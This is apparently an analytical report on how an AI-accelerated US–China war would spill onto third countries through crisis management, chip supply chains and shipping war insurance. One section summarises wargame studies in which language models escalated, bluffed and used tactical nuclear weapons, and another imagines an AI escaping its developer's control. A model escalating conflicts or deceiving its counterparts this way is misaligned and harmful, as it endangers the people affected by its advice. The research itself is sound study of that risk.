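If AI speeds up the fighting, other countries and businesses will also have less time to stop the war or get out of its way. In 1914, twelve days passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war. If the fighting goes from one strike to hundreds in an afternoon, mediators, ships and central banks will be too late. A foreign minister who hopes to mediate has to learn what happened, reach both leaders and offer them something they can accept. A ship sailing at 15 knots covers only 360 nautical miles in a day. A central bank that wants to move reserves out of a belligerent's banks needs those banks to be open and willing to pay.

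Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, trace how this could turn a small war into a large one. The superpowers backed opposite sides in many Cold War conflicts without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues credit this to careful and sometimes barely successful crisis management, helped by direct communication, by having hours to decide, and by being able to keep some distance from what an ally did. They expect AI to shorten the time and reduce the distance. They write the risk as a product:

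risk = *R*(war) × *R*(involvement) × *R*(escalation) × (1 − *R*(de-escalation))

The terms are the rate of smaller wars, the chance that major powers join opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that somebody defuses it. When crisis management usually works, even a small drop in its success rate can greatly increase the risk of a major war. To use invented numbers, if diplomats defuse 95 per cent of dangerous crises and AI reduces this to 90 per cent, the share that becomes a major war doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the likely direction of change in each term but not its size, and they note that AI could also help with crisis management.

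AI cannot speed up every part of a war. To invade Taiwan, China would have to gather ships, fuel and troops, and other countries would probably see the build-up for weeks. Insurers and shipowners could use that time to prepare. They would have much less warning of a cyberattack or a missile strike on a few data centres, which needs no such build-up.

### Language models in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI systems would escalate conflicts if they made the decisions. In each simulation, one language model played eight imaginary countries. On each of fourteen simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. The simulations covered five models and three starting situations, one of them neutral. All five models escalated to some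 degree, often by building up arms, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained to follow instructions safely, and a sensible military would not use that version.

That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed on how aggressively to act. The simulated team members hardly argued, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference.

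Newer models played more cleverly but were no more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose its actual move, so it could bluff. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying if the main effect of military AI is to leave less time for decisions.

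These rates do not predict how a real command would behave. The models had only a few pages of text to work from, nuclear strikes were among the options offered, and choosing one had no real consequences. Twenty-one games is also a small sample. No government has announced that it lets a language model decide whether to go to war. The experiments are more relevant to the advice that officers might get from such a model, especially tired officers who have come to trust it.

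### AI in the 2026 Iran war

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces were using AI against Iran to sift large amounts of data, and that work that used to take hours or days could now take seconds. He said people still made the final decisions on what to strike. The Washington Post reported that month that Maven, a military targeting system from Palantir, used Anthropic's Claude to suggest hundreds of targets, provide their coordinates and rank them.

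An admiral has reasons to describe his tools as fast and under control, and neither account lets us compare the campaign with the same one fought without AI. The opening wave of airstrikes was very large, but American planners also organised huge opening air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, long before language models existed. AI probably let fewer people process more targets. It contributed much less to the harm to third countries, which came mostly from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

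### Shared systems as targets

Military AI needs a lot of computing power, much of it from companies that also serve civilians. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 Atlantic Council study made with the office of NATO's chief scientist, reports that commercial satellites and cloud-linked data centres now underpin military networks. An enemy can therefore disrupt a military AI system by hacking the model, corrupting its training data, jamming its sensors, cutting the cables that feed it or blowing up the data centre it runs in.

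Civilian use does not fully protect a data center that an army also uses. Under the law of war, a belligerent may attack it if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, destroying it brings a definite military advantage, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. A missile cannot hit only the servers that the army rents. Because a cloud company can move work between sites, the attacker may not know which servers those are, and so has a reason to hit several sites.

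An attack on a data centre can hurt third countries if their hospitals and banks rent space in the same data centre as a belligerent's army, or if the data centre stands on their own soil, as Amazon's did when strikes hit its sites in the Gulf during the 2026 war. A belligerent could also harm them without an attack, by ordering its cloud and satellite companies to serve the armed forces first. The sabotage that MAIM predicts would make targets of chip factories and the power stations that supply data centres, even if no army used them. Katzke and Futerman name data centres and chip factories as likely targets of a pre-emptive attack.

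Armies relied on civilian telegraphs, railways and power plants long before AI, and enemies attacked them. AI adds to this vulnerability mainly by concentrating much military and civilian work in a few very large data centers.

### How much of this is new

The Atlantic Council study reaches a similarly restrained conclusion, based on expert interviews, a workshop in Washington and modelled scenarios. Its researchers found that military AI creates no vulnerabilities different in kind from existing cyber risks. They do not think that using AI by itself raises or lowers the nuclear threshold, and they expect governments to react to what an attack hits and how many people it kills. Workshop participants preferred to answer an imaginary swarm of AI-guided drones over the Baltic with diplomacy and electronic warfare. They regarded a nuclear burst to disable the drones' electronics as politically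 unacceptable.

The study finds that artificial intelligence creates more room for error. Commanders have less time and may be flooded with poor data. The systems are complicated enough to fail by accident, and such failures can be hard to distinguish from enemy interference. The researchers judged people to be the weakest part of the system, because they fall for fake emails, trust their first impressions and lose skills they no longer practise.

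These are the views of experts in one alliance about an imagined attack, and officials facing real casualties might choose differently. The finding also concerns AI that armies can use in the next ten years, so it does not contradict arguments about superintelligence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* argues that there is no single "military AI" and no single "deterrence", so general claims about how one affects the other mean little. More room for error is still a danger to third countries, because a war that starts when somebody mistakes a software failure for an attack would close the same ports and banks as a planned one.

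### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have taken one step against that kind of mistake. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks that it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

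A channel between Washington and Beijing would be most useful if, for instance, a Chinese data centre failed and China suspected American sabotage, or if an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers abroad. An American official could use it to explain the incident before China retaliated. But China would have to believe a denial that a guilty government would also give, and each side would have to be sure that the message was not forged. The channel would do less to prevent a deliberate attack. It also connects only two governments, so a third country whose data centre or port was in danger would have to rely on one of them for a warning.

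## Chips, minerals and production

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would stop factories in countries outside the conflict, because those factories use Taiwanese chips and Chinese magnets and could not quickly get them elsewhere. Economists' estimates of first-year losses from a Taiwan crisis range from under 3 per cent of world output to more than 15 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the estimates cover different crises, such as a blockade or a war. Much of the rest depends on how much they assume a manufacturer can still make when one part is missing.

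### Why a cheap part can matter so much

Economists usually start from a rule that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one producer in a competitive economy becomes slightly less productive, then

change in the economy's output = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × change in its productivity

If an industry with sales worth 3 per cent of GDP becomes 1 per cent less productive, total output therefore falls by 0.03 per cent, regardless of who the industry's customers are or how long the supply chains run.

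The rule works only for small shocks. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), the economist David Baqaee points out that electricity generation in the United States has about the same sales as Walmart, roughly 3 per cent of GDP. If Walmart closed, its customers would go to other shops, but most other businesses would have to close if the power stations did. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large shocks. When electricity becomes scarce, its price soars, so buyers spend a growing share of their income on it and each further loss does more harm than the one before. Baqaee reports that allowing for this almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks.

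How fast the harm grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. This is the percentage by which firms shift the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At *σ* = 0 the recipe is fixed, as with one steering wheel per car. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard formula for an economy that combines one scarce input with everything else. If normal output is 1 and the other inputs stay the same, it becomes

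*Y* = (*a* × *g*ʳ + 1 − *a*)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *a* is the scarce input's share of costs and *g* is the fraction of its normal supply that still arrives. Suppose an input with a 1 per cent cost share loses 62 per cent of its supply, so *g* is 0.38. At *σ* = 0.2, *r* is −4 and *g*ʳ is about 48. The bracket comes to 1.47 and output is 0.91, about 9 per cent below normal. Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.62 per cent.

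| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply falls 20% | Output lost if supply falls 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 52% |
| 0 (none) | 20% | 62% |

Moll and colleagues use the 20 per cent cut to argue that even a very small ability to substitute gives strong protection. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, the loss is 2.7 per cent instead of 20. But with a 62 per cent cut, the same elasticity hardly helps. An economy that copes well with a moderate shortage may therefore still collapse in a deep one.

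### How much comes from Taiwan

The 62 per cent figure comes from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, which estimated that losing Taiwan would remove that share of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations rather than store data. It would also remove 31 per cent of the less advanced ones, which go into cars and household electronics. The 1 per cent cost share is also realistic. A trade forecast in the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict* put world chip sales at about $975 billion in 2026, which is a little under 1 per cent of world output.

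The widely quoted figure that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of advanced chips covers only chips with features smaller than 10 nanometres. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* cites it from a 2021 industry study. Bloomberg's figure, which is about a third lower, uses capacity data from 2024. The dates and probably the definitions differ, so the gap does not show that Taiwan lost a third of its share. TSMC alone earns about 70 per cent of the revenue of the world's foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs.

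### Bloomberg's model of a war

The Bloomberg economists imagine that China invades Taiwan and the United States intervenes. The fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, neither power strikes the other's homeland, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. They think such a war might last a few months but calculate the cost of a year-long one, partly to keep the figures comparable with their other work.

For chips, the economists assume that the world loses Taiwan's production and that China stops its own exports, which removes another 32 per cent of capacity for older chips. Export controls, blocked shipping and missing Taiwanese materials make the shortage worse. The decisive assumption is that output in every industry that uses chips falls in line with the supply of chips, which is the *σ* = 0 row of the table. Outside China, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 75 per cent,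 and production in the other chip-using industries, including cars, falls by 65 per cent. Chinese manufacturers face a smaller shortfall of 30 per cent, because China keeps its own chips. The economists then use tables of who buys from whom to trace the effect on other industries, such as steelmakers that sell to carmakers.

In the economists' scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely. They represent sanctions by America's allies as 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, and assume that China retaliates. Ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia lose capacity. To avoid double-counting losses, the economists include only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock in each industry. They add a financial panic about as severe as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

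World output falls by 9.6 per cent in the first year, or about $10.6 trillion. Taiwan loses 40 per cent, which the economists assumed from other modern wars rather than calculated. South Korea loses 23 per cent, Japan 14.7, China 11, the European Union 10.9, India 8, the United States 6.6 and Britain 6.1. South Korea, Japan and the European Union lose a larger share of their output than the United States, which is fighting the war. So does India, which would probably stay out, though some of the other countries might join. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of the South Korean loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance.

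It is possible to check the chip part by hand. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 per cent of the world's value added, meaning the value of what they make minus the value of what they buy in. If their output falls by 65 to 75 per cent, the direct loss is

5.3% × 0.65 = 3.4% to 5.3% × 0.75 = 4.0%

of world output. That is a maximum, because Chinese factories lose much less. At least 5.6 of the 9.6 points must therefore come from suppliers of the stricken industries, lost trade and financial panic. Bloomberg also gives an extreme case in which all chip-using production stops, and the world loses more than 15 per cent. Even then the direct loss cannot exceed 5.3 per cent, so roughly two-thirds of that total rests on how the economists model the knock-on effects.

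The report's figures for cars are much less secure than those for smartphones. Bloomberg's industry analysts say that Taiwan supplies about 18 per cent of the chips that carmakers need, yet in the economists' model of a blockade, car production falls by 30 per cent. A car needs many different chips, so losing 18 per cent of the supply could stop production of far more than 18 per cent of cars. But the analysts also say that manufacturers elsewhere can replace the older chips used in battery-electric cars more easily than the newest chips. Only Taiwan makes the processors that the iPhone relies on, and the analysts think that Apple could lose over 90 per cent of its iPhone sales.

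The model leaves out other effects that would make the war more costly. It includes no loss of critical minerals or magnets, although Bloomberg expects China to ban their export immediately. It also includes no slump in AI investment or crash in AI share prices beyond the general panic. The economists assume the war does not escalate beyond Asia, but warn that the risk would be significant.

### Estimates for a blockade

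A blockade, in which China cuts off Taiwan without fighting the United States, would cost less. Bloomberg puts the world's loss at 5.3 per cent over a year, mostly because of chips. China could disrupt chip production without hitting any factory, because factories need imported materials and very steady electricity. Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages* reports a warning from the consultancy Oxford Economics that voltage changes lasting milliseconds can ruin a whole batch of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut.

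The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, gives a much lower estimate of a blockade's cost on its site Vision of Humanity, at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of world output, in the first year. The two estimates differ even more on losses outside China and Taiwan. The institute expects China and Taiwan to lose $1.6 trillion and everyone else $1.1 trillion. Bloomberg's percentages imply a world loss of nearly $6 trillion, with perhaps $2 trillion falling on China and Taiwan and about $4 trillion on the rest of the world, nearly four times the institute's figure. The institute expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by almost 40 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent in Bloomberg's estimate. Bloomberg expects most of the damage to occur abroad, in factories that run out of chips, and the institute seems to give that damage much less weight. The institute's article does not explain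 its method in enough detail to judge which estimate is better.

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. This figure is low but does not contradict Bloomberg's, because Rhodium said it was not estimating lost GDP. Its total includes $1.6 trillion of revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips. Revenue is larger than value added, because a phone maker's revenue includes what it pays for screens and batteries. But Rhodium left out sanctions, military escalation and all second-order effects, and called its total a floor.

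Other estimates match or exceed Bloomberg's. Lien Hsien-ming, head of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taiwan, suggested that lost chip production alone would cut world GDP by 6 to 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*. A 2016 RAND study, summarised in Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024), estimated that a severe year-long war would cost China 25 to 35 per cent of its GDP and the United States 5 to 10 per cent.

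Agreement among the high estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all assume that production falls one for one with chip supply. Bloomberg's earlier model, which put the world's loss at 10.2 per cent, made this assumption. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, published in January 2024, named it as a key uncertainty, because the outcome could be better if other countries raised chip output or manufacturers found workarounds, and worse if Taiwanese chips proved irreplaceable across many products.

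### What happened when parts ran out

Real shortages give some idea of how manufacturers cope. The earthquake and tsunami that hit north-eastern Japan in March 2011 are especially useful to study because they closed factories for reasons unrelated to the economy. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019), Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied American factories owned by Japanese companies. In the months after the earthquake, the factories' output fell roughly one for one with their imports from Japan. This is what would happen if factories followed a fixed recipe, so it supports Bloomberg's assumption for the short run.

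Vasco Carvalho and colleagues, in *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), followed the same disaster through Japanese firms. It hurt the suppliers and customers of firms in the disaster area, and then their suppliers and customers in turn. But it reduced Japan's growth over the next year by about half a percentage point. A factory that lost a part could not replace it, but the national effect was limited because most of the Japanese economy did not need parts from the damaged region and undamaged firms could fill some of the gaps.

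The chip shortage of 2021 was broader. Rhodium reports that car production fell by around 13 per cent on average in Europe, nearly 20 per cent in Germany and over 25 per cent in Italy. Some carmakers stretched their chip supplies a little by selling vehicles without heated seats or touchscreens, a substitution that a fixed recipe rules out.

In 2025 governments caused shortages on purpose. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong, compact magnets. Those magnets go into electric motors, including the small ones in car seats and windscreen wipers. On 4 April, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials approved licences slowly, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago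 for a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. Exports recovered over the summer after Washington and Beijing reached a truce. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi.

A second dispute that autumn involved far simpler chips than the ones Taiwan is known for. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes basic components such as diodes, which cost a few cents and go into almost every car. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions because it feared the owner would move production and know-how out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from the Chinese plant that packages most of Nexperia's chips. Within weeks Honda had stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China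 began granting exemptions in November.

Factories stopped in Mexico and Japan even though neither country had any part in the disputes. The episodes also show that a part as simple as a diode can be a chokepoint, because a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it. Both shortages were brief, and world output kept growing throughout. They are good evidence that a plant can stop within weeks because it lacks a cheap part, but they reveal little about the effects of a year-long shortage. A wartime shortage could last longer, because China would have no reason to start approving licences again after two months.

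### Germany without Russian gas

The best test of a longer shortage is Germany in 2022, where the gloomiest forecasts proved too pessimistic. Germany imported about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted that losing this gas would cut output by 6 to 12 per cent, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. The pessimists argued that shortages would cascade, because without gas there would be less glass, without glass no bottles, and without bottles no medicine. Economists including Moll and Schularick predicted a loss of 1 to 3 per cent, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such use of mathematical models irresponsible.

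Russia began cutting gas supplies to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. According to Moll and colleagues, German GDP still grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and by 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023. Germany bought gas from other countries, partly as liquefied gas through Dutch ports. Total gas use fell by about 20 per cent, and industrial use by 26 per cent. Production of chemicals, glass and other gas-intensive goods fell by up to 20 per cent, but the rest of industry was hardly affected.

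Moll and colleagues argue that the cascade did not happen because a whole economy can adapt in ways that a single factory cannot. A chemical plant may be unable to make ammonia without gas, but its customers can buy ammonia from abroad, and BASF found that it could make ammonia at a plant in the United States and ship it to Germany. One glassmaker switched its furnaces from gas to oil. Each such change stops the shortage from spreading at one point in the supply chain, so an economy can be fairly flexible even when almost none of its individual processes are.

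Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, dispute this favourable account. They estimate that the energy crisis cost Germany about 4 per cent of GDP within a year, mainly by interrupting the recovery from Covid, and that output in early 2024 was 7 per cent below its earlier trend. They also point out that Germany's net gas imports rose by 0.7 per cent in 2022, because Germany re-exported much less and the government bought replacement gas at almost any price. On this view, Germany largely avoided the supply shock instead of adapting to it.

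Both sides are assessing their own forecasts, since Krebs had written one of those that predicted a 12 per cent loss. His later figure is nevertheless much closer to the optimists' range than to his old forecast, even though it covers the whole energy crisis and not only the end of Russian supplies. The point about imports is a stronger objection to the optimists' view. If other countries supplied the missing gas, the case is weaker evidence of how an economy manages without an input, and others bore part of the loss. Asian imports of liquefied gas fell by almost a fifth in 2022, and Moll and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of that was due to high prices and how much to a slow recovery after Covid.

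### How far chips resemble gas

Moll and colleagues think the German case shows that market economies adapt better than people expect, and they apply this lesson to China and Taiwan. The strongest reason to doubt it is the size of the shortage. Germany could buy gas elsewhere because only one supplier had cut it off. If Taiwan's factories stopped, every country would lose the same chips at once, and no outside seller could replace them. Importing the finished product, which worked for BASF's customers, would also be harder because foreign phone makers would lack the same chips. Neutral countries might buy more electronics from China, whose factories lose less in Bloomberg's model, but only if ships could get through and China were willing to sell.

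Unlike gas, chips are also not interchangeable. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that companies cannot easily stockpile chips or substitute one for another, since a new chip can require new software and fresh safety certification. It is right about substitution but overstates the difficulty of stockpiling. Chips are small and keep well, though a manufacturer needs many types and cannot be sure which will run short. A carmaker that uses the same designs for years could build a large buffer, whereas a phone maker's stock would soon be out of date. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) recommends that Europe and Taiwan agree on stockpiling and early warning. Bloomberg expects that, without such preparation, a blockade would exhaust chip stocks within weeks.

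New chip supply would take longer to arrive than Germany's replacement gas, which was on ships within months. An advanced chip factory can cost more than $20 billion and take three to five years to start production, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*.

In some ways, a chip shortage is easier to bear than a gas shortage. A household needs more gas every day, but a phone or car lasts for years. If nobody could buy a new phone for a year, most people would keep their old one. GDP would fall by the full value of the missing phones, but the harm to the people who wanted them would be smaller. Going without a hospital scanner or power-grid component would do more harm, so a sensible government would send scarce chips to those uses first.

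Moll and colleagues also offer a way to test whether a gloomy forecast is plausible. An input is a severe bottleneck only if buyers would pay enormous sums for a little more of it, so a large predicted loss implies a huge rise in spending on that input. The formula's 9 per cent loss at *σ* = 0.2 implies that the economy would spend a third of its income on chips. That is hard to believe, since many buyers would find an alternative or go without well before then. If chip spending rose tenfold, to 10 per cent of income, the loss would be about 4 per cent, which is close to the direct loss in Bloomberg's model but far below the model's total loss.

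The check depends on prices being free to rise. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, stresses that such predictions assume governments preserve price signals and incentives, and notes that there are plenty of examples of bad policy. In a war, governments would probably ban exports and reserve chips for weapons, so a Brazilian tractor factory might be unable to buy chips at any price.

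Assuming no substitution is therefore reasonable for advanced chips in the first few months of a war, but too pessimistic for cars and machinery over a full year. Correcting this would lower Bloomberg's estimate, while adding the missing minerals would raise it. Nobody has published a calculation that does both, so a world loss somewhat below 9.6 per cent is no better supported than one somewhat above it. Either would be far worse for most third countries than the German gas crisis was for Germany.

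### What AI adds

The AI boom has made the world more dependent on Taiwan, which was already a chokepoint in chip production. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 60 to 64 per cent in 2024, which Vision of Humanity attributes to demand for AI, smartphone and advanced computing chips. World chip sales were about $770 billion in 2025 and are forecast to rise by more than a quarter, to $975 billion, in 2026. The Observer Research Foundation cites a McKinsey estimate that sales could reach about $1.6 trillion by 2030, with AI and data centres among the main reasons.

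In the formula, this raises *a*, the share of spending that goes on the scarce input. If chips grew from 1 to 2 per cent of the economy's costs, the loss from a 62 per cent cut at *σ* = 0.2 would rise from about 9 per cent to about 15 per cent. AI would then have made the same war considerably more harmful to third countries, even if the war was fought in the same way.

That probably overstates the effect, because the extra chips are used differently. A carmaker that runs out of chips has to stop production, but a cloud company that cannot get new AI chips can keep running the ones it has. The shortage would first hurt businesses that build and equip new data centres. South Korean firms, for example, would lose sales of the memory chips that go into AI servers alongside processors from Taiwan, even if their own factories were untouched. Users of AI would feel the shortage later, as demand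 outgrew the existing machines and old chips failed.

The dependence could become more dangerous as other industries build AI into their work. A bank that uses AI to draft letters can go back to writing them by hand, but a factory that has redesigned its production around AI may have no fallback, so its *σ* would be closer to zero. New factories in the United States, Japan and Europe will reduce Taiwan's share of chip production. But if demand for AI chips grows faster than those factories' output, the world could still suffer more from losing Taiwan's supply than it would today.

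## Shipping and war insurance

If the United States and China went to war, most war insurance on merchant ships would end immediately worldwide. Standard marine war policies contain a clause that ends cover if war breaks out between any of five named major powers. The clause did not apply to the 2026 Iran war because the United States was the only one of the five fighting. Insurers kept selling cover for the Strait of Hormuz at a much higher price, and by October most of the Gulf's oil was reaching buyers again.

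### How insurers cover a voyage

A merchant voyage usually involves four kinds of insurance. Hull insurance pays for damage to the ship, and cargo insurance pays the owner of the goods. Liability insurance pays people whom the ship harms, such as an injured sailor or a fishing town with oil on its beaches. Most shipowners buy it from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which they own jointly. Twelve of these clubs insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Schuler (2026), in *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit*. Owners buy the fourth kind, war-risk insurance, separately because standard hull and liability policies exclude war, as the law firm HFW explains in *Has Putin torn up your contracts*.

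Even an owner willing to risk the ship may be unable to sail without insurance. Ship loans normally require war cover, so that a bank that has lent $60 million against a tanker can recover its money if a missile sinks the ship. Ports want someone to pay if a ship blocks the channel or spills its fuel, and international conventions require most oil tankers to carry proof of pollution insurance.

War cover costs very little in peacetime. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, calculates that insuring an average family car at the same rate would cost less than £1 a year. Insurers can charge so little because they can change the terms quickly when a war starts.

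### How a notice of cancellation works

Under The Swedish Club's *Club Clauses for War Risk Insurance 2026*, either side can cancel war cover with seven days' notice, and the insurer will reinstate it if the two sides agree on a new price in that time. Steamship Mutual's *Notice of Cancellation Administration Clause* cuts the notice to 72 hours if the circumstances involve Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A ship can leave the Persian Gulf from any port there within 72 hours if the Strait of Hormuz is open.

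On 1 March 2026, the day after the Iran war began, reinsurers, which insure the insurers, cancelled their war cover for the Gulf. Any insurer that kept its own cover in place would have had to pay claims alone. Gard's *01/2026 Notice of cancellation for war risks* (2026) shows that the Norwegian insurer passed the cancellation on, excluding war in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman from around twenty types of policy from 5 March. These were mainly policies for charterers (companies that hire ships), crews and offshore rigs. Shipowners kept the war cover they held as members of Gard. Skuld's *General notice of cancellation in respect of certain war risks* (2026) records that, from 9 March, another Norwegian insurer let customers buy back the cancelled cover.

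Such a notice can stop a ship even if nobody has attacked it. Suppose a tanker is loading in Kuwait on 3 March, and the charterer's liability cover for the Gulf will end in two days. The charterer doesn't yet know what replacement cover will cost, so it can't tell whether the voyage will make money, and the tanker waits.

People in the industry disagreed about how often this happened. In early March the Joint Maritime Information Center suggested that insurance might now be the main limit on traffic. The Lloyd's Market Association denied this three weeks later. In its survey of the main marine war insurers at Lloyd's, 88 per cent of those that replied were still willing to insure hulls. It argued that ships stayed away because captains and owners thought the passage too dangerous for their crews. The association has an interest in clearing insurers of blame, but Bloomberg Law's *War Insurance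 Available for Ships Crossing Hormuz, LMA Says* (2026) reports similar remarks from the insurance broker Arthur J. Gallagher.

The price of cover also supports the association's view, at least for oil. By mid-March, cover cost about 5 per cent of a ship's value, roughly five times as much as in the first days of the war, according to Insurance Journal (2026). For a $100 million supertanker carrying two million barrels, that is $5 million, or $2.50 a barrel, which buyers could afford when oil cost around $100. Cheap cargo is more vulnerable. For a $30 million ship carrying 60,000 tonnes of grain, the same rate adds $25 a tonne, perhaps a tenth of the grain's price.

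### The five-powers clause

Under the five-powers clause in The Swedish Club's terms, war cover ends automatically if any two of the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Russia and China go to war with each other, "whether there be a declaration of war or not". Shipowners don't get the few days' warning or the offer of new terms that come with a notice of cancellation. The policy also excludes losses that arise from the outbreak of such a war.

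Insurers adopted an early version in the late 1940s, when they feared that claims from another world war would bankrupt them. *Miller's Marine War Risks*, a legal textbook on i-law, dates the present list to when the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were the only states with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired nuclear weapons, but the list has not changed.

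The clause applies everywhere, so if American and Chinese warships began fighting near Taiwan, a Greek ship carrying Brazilian grain to Egypt would lose its war cover mid-Atlantic. HFW notes that all the war cover shipowners can buy back for their liabilities contains an automatic termination provision. That includes the clubs' cover for their members, which continued through the Iran war and the cancellations of March 2026 but would end in a war between major powers.

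Other shipping contracts have similar provisions. Under the *War Cancellation Clause 2004* (2004) from BIMCO, an international shipowners' association, either side can cancel a ship's hire if two of the same five powers go to war. Britannia P&I's *Additional Insurances* lets the insurer exclude some cover in areas it names, and such a war automatically extends the exclusion to every country and port.

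The clause applies only if two of the five powers fight each other, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not trigger it, and neither would a war between China and Japan alone. It ends only war cover, so an owner whose ship sinks in a storm can still claim. Some policies use the narrower *Five Powers War Clause JC2023-024*, which excludes losses from a war between the powers but does not terminate the policy, so the policy could still cover an unrelated war. The *Five Powers War Exclusion* used by Jubilee General, a Pakistani insurer, also applies if NATO invokes its collective defence article.

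No British or American court has yet had to apply the clause, so nobody can be sure how much fighting would trigger it. The nearest precedent concerns a Japanese charter contract that the shipowner could cancel if war broke out involving Japan. The owner cancelled in 1937, when Japan was bombing Chinese cities but the British government declined to say whether a war existed. The English Court of Appeal sided with the owner in 1939, reasoning that the parties had meant "war" in the common-sense way businessmen would understand it.

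A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would not meet the test if the United States stayed out. If an American escort and a Chinese destroyer exchanged fire for an hour and then stopped, lawyers could argue either way. Long before a court settled the question, shipowners would have to decide whether to sail, and many would assume they had no cover.

### What governments could insure

Insurers could sell new policies after the old ones ended, perhaps for routes far from the fighting. But reinsurers would also fear enormous claims, so governments would probably have to provide much of the cover. Britain and the United States did this in both world wars, and both still have laws that let them insure merchant ships when private insurers will not.

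A government can replace hull, cargo and liability cover because it can borrow or tax to pay claims that would bankrupt an insurer, but it can't make the voyage safe. In March 2026 the Trump administration planned a $20 billion reinsurance scheme for Hormuz, backed by the insurer Chubb, according to Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s CEO Says It’s Critical Mideast War Cover Stays Available* (2026). Lloyd's insurers also offered to work with the White House, as The Maritime Executive's *Lloyd's Stands Ready to Work With U.S. on Insurance for Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports. Ships still avoided Hormuz that month. The sum would be small for a global war, since it would replace only 200 tankers worth $100 million each.

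Countries outside the war would find it harder to insure their shipping. A belligerent government would probably insure its own trade and military supplies first, and it might refuse to cover ships that also called at enemy ports. A rich importer could insure its own supplies, as Japan did in 2012 when European sanctions stopped insurers from covering tankers carrying Iranian oil. Shipowners might not trust a poorer country's promise to replace a $100 million ship.

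### Traffic through Hormuz

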